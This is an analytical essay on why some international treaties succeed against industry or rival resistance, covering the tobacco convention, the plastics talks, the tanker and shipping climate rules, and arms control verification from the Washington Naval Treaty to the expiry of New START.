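The moratorium cannot explain most of that fall. Twenty-one whaling fleets worked in the Antarctic in 1961–62, but the agreement on national shares in 1966, sixteen years before the moratorium vote, covered only nine. By the early 1980s the reported world catch was below 15,000. Companies had run out of large whales to hunt, and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. Demand for whale meat also collapsed. Japanese consumption fell from about 233,000 tonnes in 1962 to around 2,000 tonnes a year recently.

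The ban did reduce the whaling that remained. Japan's Antarctic fleet took 1,941 minke whales in its last commercial season, 1986–87, and 273 in its first season under research permits. The ban and the American threat behind it are the most likely cause of such a sudden drop, since minkes were still plentiful.

Lost demand probably matters more now. Japan was killing more than 600 whales a year under research permits before it left the IWC. In 2023, when the moratorium no longer bound it, Japan caught fewer than half as many and did not fill the quota it had set itself.

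## Treaties opposed by the industry they regulate: tobacco, plastics and shipping

DuPont could sell other refrigerants once governments banned CFCs. Cigarette makers and plastics producers have no comparable substitute, so an effective treaty would shrink their main business. Tobacco companies do sell e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, but they still earn most of their money from cigarettes. Governments agreed on a tobacco treaty anyway, in 2003, while talks on plastics since 2022 have produced no treaty. Shipowners lost a fight over oil pollution rules in the 1970s and are now divided over a climate rule that other interests have stalled.

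### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in February 2005. It had 181 members when *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) evaluated it. Members have three years to require health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main sides of a packet, and five years to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. Other duties are looser. For example, the convention encourages high taxes but lets each government set the rates. Japan, whose government then owned about two-thirds of Japan Tobacco, pressed for wording that gave governments more discretion.

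The tobacco convention sets no penalty for members that do nothing to implement it and no trade measures against states that don't join. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, never joined.

The most unusual provision of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is Article 5.3, which requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2000 a committee of experts had used tobacco companies' own documents to show that the companies had spent years trying to undermine the WHO's work on tobacco. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary and in public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes. They also advise governments to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other tobacco company.

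Article 5.3 is a rule against regulatory capture, but members apply it unevenly. It covers health policy on tobacco, so a finance or farm ministry may still work closely with tobacco companies. China has about a third of the world's smokers, and state-owned companies sell them most of their cigarettes. The agency that runs the state monopoly has also helped oversee China's compliance with the convention.

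### Plain packaging in court

Tobacco companies also fought the new measures in court. In 2012, they lost a challenge in Australia's High Court to a requirement that all cigarettes come in drab brown packets with large warnings and the brand name in standard type. The requirement took effect that December.

Philip Morris also brought a claim through its Hong Kong subsidiary, under a 1993 treaty that let Hong Kong investors take Australia to arbitration. The subsidiary had acquired the Australian business in February 2011, ten months after the government announced plain packaging. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because the company had restructured in order to sue. They therefore never decided whether plain packaging breached the investment treaty.

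Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia all filed complaints against Australia's plain packaging law, and British American Tobacco and Philip Morris helped some of them pay their legal costs. Ukraine dropped out, and the others lost in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost again in 2020. The tobacco convention did not oblige Australia to adopt plain packaging, but its guidelines recommended considering it. The WTO panel took those guidelines into account, so even a treaty with weak obligations can help a government defend a strong law.

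The industry lost each of these cases but gained time in other countries. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law, and its own plain packaging took effect only in 2018. Poorer governments have more to fear from an expensive case, even one they would probably win. A BMJ blog post described how the industry threatened lawsuits to get strong measures abandoned.

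### Did the convention reduce smoking?

Hoffman and colleagues collected figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the world total. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a continued fall after the tobacco treaty was adopted in 2003 would not be evidence that the treaty worked. The researchers therefore tested whether consumption fell faster after 2003 than before.

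Hoffman and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and tests whether later figures depart from it. They also modelled each country's cigarette consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. They found no significant acceleration in the decline of consumption with either method, including when they moved the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the convention became binding in each country.

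The result does not rule out a useful effect. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted, but only a gap of more than 364 would have been statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. The convention could therefore have reduced smoking by up to about 200 cigarettes per adult a year without the study detecting it.

The world average also hid a large difference between countries. By 2013, the average adult in rich countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Rising incomes may explain part of the increase. Hoffman and colleagues also suggested, without testing the idea, that companies facing stricter rules in rich countries had moved their marketing to poorer ones, much as factories might move to countries without climate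 limits.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They compared the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, and counted smokers under 25 instead of cigarettes, because most lifelong smokers start by that age. They found 24 million fewer young smokers than expected from the earlier trends, a reduction of 15.5 per cent, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit.

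Paraje and colleagues criticised the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for dating the convention's effect from 2003, when only five countries had ratified it, and for relying on trends that went back to 1970. The criticism of the date is only partly fair, since Hoffman and colleagues also tested the year in which each country became bound. The later study also has problems. Its data come partly from models that fill gaps between surveys, which can smooth away the sudden changes that the method is meant to detect. The margin of error on the 24 million runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The study also leaves out China, where smoking among young people rose after ratification.

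The two studies also disagree about where smoking fell. In the later one, youth smoking fell furthest below its earlier trend in low-income countries and ended above it in rich ones, the reverse of the earlier study's pattern. Cigarettes per adult and the number of young smokers can move differently, but this reversal makes both estimates hard to rely on. Leaving out China cannot explain the difference, because Hoffman and colleagues got the same global result without China. Neither study had a good comparison group, because nearly every country joined the treaty.

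The case for particular measures is much stronger. Hoffman and colleagues accept that advertising bans, smoke-free laws, warnings and taxes reduce smoking where governments carry them out. Paraje and colleagues identified 23 countries where tax as a share of the leading brand's price rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012. Youth smoking there ended about 22 per cent below the earlier trend, compared with 7 per cent in countries with smaller increases or none. Governments that raise taxes may also enforce other rules more strictly, so the tax probably does not account for the whole difference.

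It is less clear how many governments acted because of the convention. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) points out that Argentina has strong smoke-free laws, warnings and taxes without being a member. It also cites research finding that more countries achieved significant declines in smoking between 1990 and 2005 than in the following decade. Most likely, the convention spread good policies and gave governments legal cover for them, but was too weak to change smoking worldwide by an amount that researchers can agree on.

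The finding of no effect was also useful to people who wanted a different policy. In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), Derek Yach and two colleagues welcomed the study and called for more use of less harmful tobacco products. Yach had helped develop the convention at the WHO. By then he ran a foundation to which Philip Morris International, which sold such products, had pledged $80 million a year. The foundation said the company had no control over its work.

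### Plastics and the consensus rule

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty covering the full life cycle of plastic, including production, design and disposal (EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*). Countries have since disagreed about whether this mandate means limiting how much plastic the world makes.

Companies make most plastic from oil and gas. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2018 that petrochemicals would account for more than a third of the growth in world oil demand to 2030. A production cap would therefore hurt oil-producing states as well as chemical companies, which gives these governments a reason to oppose it even without lobbying. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, about 100 countries want the treaty to address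 production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The United States prefers provisions on waste management and reuse.

Supporters of a cap on plastic production argue that waste services cannot keep up if production keeps growing. The industry replies that caps would raise costs and have unintended consequences. The objection has some merit, because plastic has thousands of uses and no single material could replace it in all of them. But a treaty confined to waste would depend on good rubbish collection in every country, including those that can least afford it.

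Industry has been much closer to the plastics talks than to the tobacco convention, because no rule like Article 5.3 applies. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group that supports a cap on plastic production, counted at least 234 lobbyists for fossil fuel and chemical companies at the Geneva session in August 2025. Some sat in national delegations. Their presence does not show that they changed any government's position, and Saudi Arabia would surely have opposed a cap without them.

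The voting rule matters more, because without a vote a few determined governments can stop a treaty that most others want. The draft rules of procedure would let two-thirds of the countries adopt a text if every effort at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected in Paris in 2023. Delegates argued for two days without settling the matter and have proceeded by consensus since.

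The Geneva session was supposed to finish the treaty after a meeting in Busan, South Korea, failed to do so the year before. The first draft from the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, contained no production limit, and countries that wanted one rejected it. His second draft recognised that current levels of production and consumption were unsustainable but still set no limit. The session ended without agreement, and the chair later resigned.

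Julio Cordano of Chile replaced him in February 2026 (Chemical Processing's *Countries Elect New Chair for Global Plastics Treaty Talks* (2026)). Cordano spent the year on informal meetings between heads of delegation. The organisers excluded observers and journalists from the September meeting in Bangkok (Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026)). Closed meetings may help governments compromise, but they also remove the public attention that an industry's opponents usually depend on.

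In December Cordano circulated a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude either plastic production or production levels from the treaty. The guide also states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency told KSL that the guide resembled a wish list from the United States and Saudi Arabia. Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the result. He had earlier told The New Indian Express (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*) that he wanted a treaty adopted by consensus. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

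The 100 countries could write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. But it would not bind the United States or Saudi Arabia, and factories there could supply whatever the members stopped making. To prevent this, the members would need to restrict imports from non-members, as the ozone treaty does. Restricting trade in plastic would be far more disruptive than banning trade in refrigerants, because plastic is in so much packaging and so many other products.

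### Why tankers obeyed the more expensive rule

A group of governments did overcome industry resistance to regulating oil tankers. After unloading, a tanker would fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with the oil left on the tank walls, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker discharged about 400 tons of oil per voyage, and all tankers together at least a million tons a year.

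MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits oil discharges and requires tankers to have certain equipment. Within 50 miles of land, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may not exceed 60 litres a mile. The total for a voyage may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. Large tankers built after 1982 must have separate ballast tanks, so that seawater never enters the cargo tanks, and must wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older ships face lighter equipment requirements.

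Oil companies and shipowners generally supported the discharge limits and opposed the equipment rules. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, whereas a careful crew could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. Yet Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so he attributed the difference to their design.

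A captain could break the discharge limits at night and far from land, where patrols seldom saw him. Even when a patrol caught a ship violating the 60-litre limit, the case went to the courts of the ship's country of registration, which often had little interest in punishing its own fleet. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could detect a breach of the limit on a voyage's total discharge, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks must have dumped its washings. But those countries gained little by delaying ships that had come to load their oil. Shipowners also had only a weak financial incentive to recover oil, because much of it belonged to the cargo's owner.

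Missing equipment is much harder to hide. An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks needed a shipyard to cooperate, and then the surveyors and insurers who check a vessel before it can trade. Inspectors in any port could see that the tanks were missing, and the port could detain the ship until the owner fixed the problem. A detained tanker loses money every day, so detention penalized the owner without relying on a distant court.

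The equipment rules also needed the backing of a powerful state. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) traces them to a change of leadership from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had more power over other countries. Shipping states accepted separate ballast tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The industry had no prospect of a profitable substitute, but it could keep its business and pass on some of the cost.

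The rules did not end oil dumping. A later OECD report cited an estimate that illegal discharges from routine operations still put over eight times as much oil into the sea each year as the *Exxon Valdez* spill had. Separate tanks keep a tanker's ballast water from mixing with its oil cargo, but all ships also produce oily waste in their engine rooms.

### The shipping climate rule

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, has tried to use the same treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 its members set a goal of net-zero emissions from shipping by around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework would turn that goal into binding rules for ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions. Each ship would have to reduce its emissions per unit of fuel energy or pay for the excess. The money would go into a fund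 to reward owners of cleaner ships.

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft framework by 63 to 16, and members expected to adopt it in October. Four days before the October meeting opened, three members of President Trump's cabinet threatened port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on officials for countries that supported the framework. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and members agreed by 57 to 49.

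Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the MARPOL members voting, but postponing it required only a simple majority, so its opponents could succeed by persuading enough worried governments to wait rather than to reject the rule.

The United States went further in March 2026 and asked the IMO to drop the framework, arguing that it would promote expensive fuels that were not available, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the next committee session, which ended on 1 May, researchers at University College London counted 59 countries for continuing with the text and 51 for reopening it (Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*). Ten countries had moved from abstention to support and five had returned to support, while two had gone the other way. But if the same 110 countries had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 74 votes.

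The strongest resistance this time comes from the United States and from oil-producing states whose fuel the ships burn, rather than from shipowners. Liberia and Panama, where much of the world fleet is registered, have joined them. The European Union and Britain already have similar rules, so German owners want global rules that bind their competitors too (cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026)). DuPont had the same reason to support an ozone treaty. The International Chamber of Shipping, the industry's main association, also wants a global framework but has said that many states cannot accept this one without changes (MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026)).

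Negotiators made some progress in September. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) cites observers who thought at least two-thirds of the states backed a central system of pricing and rewards. Five more days of talks in late November did not settle the remaining differences. The IMO then dropped the 4 December session at which members could have voted, so they cannot adopt the framework before 2027 (PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026)).

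### Substitutes, votes and inspection

| Rule | Can the industry keep its business? | What the rule needs to take effect | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Partly, by selling other nicotine products | Adoption by two-thirds of the World Health Assembly and 40 ratifications | Packets, advertisements and tax rates |
| Cap on plastic production | Not at its present rate of growth | Consensus in practice, then ratification | Output of large chemical plants |
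| Tanker equipment | Yes, at a higher cost per ship | Ratification by 15 states with half of world tonnage | Tanks and pipes on board |
| Net-Zero Framework | Yes, with more expensive fuel | Two-thirds of members voting, with no later objection from a third of them or from half of world tonnage | Fuel records and the origin of the fuel |

The plastics treaty has been held up for reasons other than inspection. Large chemical plants are hard to hide, so a production cap would probably be easier to verify than a limit on litter. The climate rule for shipping is harder to check than the tanker rules were. Inspectors can measure how much fuel a ship burns, but two batches of the same fuel can have very different emissions depending on how they were made, so someone has to trace each batch back to its source.

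Majority voting would help supporters of a plastics treaty, but the IMO's climate rule has stalled even though the IMO has majority voting. An outvoted state could still refuse to ratify a plastics treaty. At the IMO, a few countries with large ship registers could block an amendment even after it had won two-thirds of the votes. The tanker rules had a similar requirement, ratification by states with half of the world's tonnage, and met it while the United States was pressing shipping states to accept stricter rules. In 2025, the United States threatened countries that supported the climate rule.

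## Arms limits between rivals: the problem of inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement is that inspecting them usually reveals information an enemy could use. A visit to a missile factory may reveal how well the missiles work, and a tour of a military base may reveal how best to attack it. Port inspectors don't create this problem when they check a tanker's ballast tanks, because they learn nothing that would help an enemy sink the ship.

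The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output. Rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce without running the race. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a government can prove it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect, so Coe and Vaynman try to explain why governments so often refuse.

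### Why a state might refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One of them can try to build a new weapon in secret. Each attempt costs money and may fail, but success would force its rival to concede more. The rival can tolerate the attempts or respond with sanctions, an attack or its own arms build-up, all of which are costly. The arming state also decides whether to admit inspectors. If it refuses, the rival has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages.

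The two can make a deal in which the arming state stays unarmed and gets better terms in return. If the rival catches it cheating, the better terms end. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of the next period relative to the present one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that outside intelligence detects an attempt | To be found |
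| k | Cost of an attempt | 0.1 |
| S | What the two states save between them by making a deal | 3 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | 8 |
| V | What the arming state gets if the deal collapses | 2.8 |

The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. In the example it is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5.2, or about 1.30. The left side is the expected penalty. The cheater loses S, the largest reward the rival can offer for good behaviour, if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. The expected penalty in the example is 0.81 + 1.89τ, where τ is the probability that outside intelligence detects cheating. The deal therefore holds only if this probability is at least about 26 per cent.

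The faster a state can build a weapon, the more closely others must monitor it. If the chance of success rises from 30 to 40 per cent, the required rate of detection rises from 26 to 43 per cent. Weapons that resemble civilian goods are also harder to detect, a problem that Vaynman later examined with Tristan Volpe. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't resemble civilian goods.

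Suppose now that outside intelligence would detect only 10 per cent of attempts to arm, but inspectors would detect 90 per cent. Inspections might still make a deal impossible. The whole dispute is worth 10 over time. Without a deal, the arming state gets 2.8, its rival gets 4.2, and conflict wastes the other 3. If the inspectors discover where the air defences are, the rival might expect 6 from an attack, so it would accept nothing less than 6 to keep the peace. The arming state could expel the inspectors and then try to arm, with a 30 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 70 per cent chance of getting 2.8, which is worth about 4.25 after costs. Together the two states would need about 10.25, more than the whole dispute is worth, so no deal can satisfy both. This happens whenever inspections raise the value of attacking above about 5.75.

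In this model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. A neutral inspector who reported only violations would solve the problem in principle, but both states would have to trust that the inspector was neutral.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

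### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check that it did. Outside intelligence was a poor alternative to inspection, since Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war. Iraq also concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and it kept the scientists who could restart the work.

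The inspectors in Iraq needed access to places that Saddam Hussein relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

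Coe and Vaynman draw here on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site connected with Saddam's security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

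Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the risk to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. There is good evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections, but it is doubtful that this would have prevented the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces immediately, and they had found no stockpiles when the invasion began four months later. By then the American government wanted to remove Saddam, and better inspections might not have changed its mind.

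### Why only navies accepted limits between the wars

Governments discussed limits on armies, air forces and navies after the First World War but agreed only on navies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

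Limits on armies and air forces would therefore have needed inspectors. The Allies had imposed inspectors on defeated Germany, and British and French officials believed the inspections had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

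### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships that none of them could easily afford. American plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships. Japan had approved a programme for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was planning larger ships of its own. The American public was tired of the race, Congress had turned against the navy's plans, and Britain was cutting its budget during a recession.

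In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many they already had. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited their total capital ship tonnage in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

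| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships to scrap, built or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 30 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 23 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 17 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |

The treaty also capped each new capital ship at 35,000 tons, with guns of no more than 16 inches. It had no provision for inspectors.

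The Japanese navy believed it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war, and the treaty gave it 60. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted because he expected the United States to outbuild Japan in an unlimited race. He also got Britain and the United States to agree not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. Japan also kept its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. In return, the Americans could finish two more battleships and the British could build two.

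Shipbuilders lost large orders, including four battlecruisers that the British government had ordered from private yards. But they had little leverage once their main customers decided to save money, because only governments bought battleships. Cigarette makers, by contrast, can keep selling to millions of smokers while they fight a treaty.

American shipbuilders tried to prevent further limits. Three companies paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the 1927 Geneva naval conference. The arrangement became public in 1929, when he sued them for more money. The conference failed, but it would probably have failed without him because the British and American navies disagreed so strongly about cruisers.

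Cruisers were the Washington treaty's main gap. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could build. Navies soon began a new race to build "treaty cruisers" of the maximum size. They also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Two of Japan's conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

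The London treaty also strengthened the Washington treaty's opponents in Japan. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the 60 per cent ratio from the start, led the Fleet Faction, a group of officers who wanted equality with Britain and the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's legal exit did far more damage than the earlier cheating by Italy, which built cruisers well over the weight limit, and France, which began more battleships than its allowance permitted.

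Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade, while countries kept arming in other ways. They found little sign in the conference transcripts and British cabinet papers they read that governments had limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, and delegates could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

### Limits that satellites could check

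The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspection from the start of the Cold War, including over the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international ownership of nuclear technology. In 1951 the CIA advised that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It recommended restricting inspections, even though it thought only inspections could prove Soviet compliance.

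The dispute over inspection determined how much nuclear testing the United States and the Soviet Union could ban. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded compulsory visits as a cover for spying. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal.

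In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels and admit each other's inspectors to their weapons factories. The Soviet Union refused. American officials were privately relieved, because they had decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either.

The two countries did reach agreement in 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One agreement froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country defences at only two sites, later reduced to one. Limiting defences was meant to remove a reason for building more missiles to overwhelm them. Each country checked the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

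Satellites also shaped the limits. They could photograph a silo but not the missile inside it, so the negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes. They could not count warheads either, and the agreement left warheads unlimited. The competition moved there, as it had moved to cruisers in the 1920s, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile.

Satellites detected the most serious breach of the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American analysts found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for six years that it had broken the treaty, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

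Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1964 freeze proposal failed and SALT succeeded because the United States had launched spy satellites in between. However, they date the SALT agreement to 1979 instead of 1972, and American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although the cameras improved greatly. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have kept it far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in an appendix footnote, while the 1972 freeze did not. Better satellites probably made SALT easier to accept, but these two cases cannot separate their effect from that of Soviet parity.

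### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence for the theory. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles travelled on trucks that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably.

The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement became more likely, American officials realised that this would also let Soviet inspectors into American plants working on stealth aircraft and radar. Some officials called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

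The most difficult site was the Soviet plant that assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Inspectors could not tell the missiles apart by their first stages, which were identical, and opening the containers would have revealed the SS-25's design. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only the second stage, which differed in size. The United States then asked for permanent access to a single production site, accepting that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some violations elsewhere.

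Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection too. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors into missile factories, which was more access than the United States wanted.

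The two countries signed the treaty that December, after arguing until the last weeks about which sites to exempt. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors watching.

### From withdrawal to expiry

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The treaty prohibited the defences that President George W. Bush wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Each country could still see whether the other was complying, so problems with verification did not cause the withdrawal.

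Verification mattered more to the end of the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile was within the limits. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away because looking at it would not establish the missile's range. The United States also wanted to be free to match China, which had built many such missiles and was not a party to the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

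That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors stopped their visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. This is close to Saddam's objection, though Putin may also have used inspections to pressure the United States. Russia also stopped sharing the required data, but both countries said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

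When New START expired on 5 February 2026, no binding limit applied to the world's two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one rival made no sense while China was expanding its arsenal and Russia had many shorter-range weapons outside the limits. Russia replied that a wider treaty should cover Britain and France.

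The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw the need for new talks soon (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later there was still no dialogue on the subject, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In October the Kremlin called the situation extremely dangerous (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

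Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. They set no date for talks and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The new declaration places no limits on weapons, but it is too early to dismiss it, since the 1985 declaration came two years before the INF Treaty.

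### Politics, hostile aims and the search for advantage

Many scholars blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Supporters of a treaty in the United States often accepted light monitoring. Opponents said the Soviet Union would cheat, and they had a good chance of finding the 34 senators needed to block the treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that this dispute depended on the danger that inspectors would learn other things of military value. Without that danger, both governments could have accepted whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical senators demanded.

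That reply holds only if the sceptics' real objection was cheating. Some opponents wanted the weapons, as the Fleet Faction did in Japan, and inspection could not have satisfied them. Domestic politics also helps to explain the INF Treaty. Akhromeyev feared that inspection would embarrass the armed forces, while Gorbachev stood to gain more control over them through outside scrutiny. The military risk of inspection may have changed less than the balance of power inside the Soviet government.

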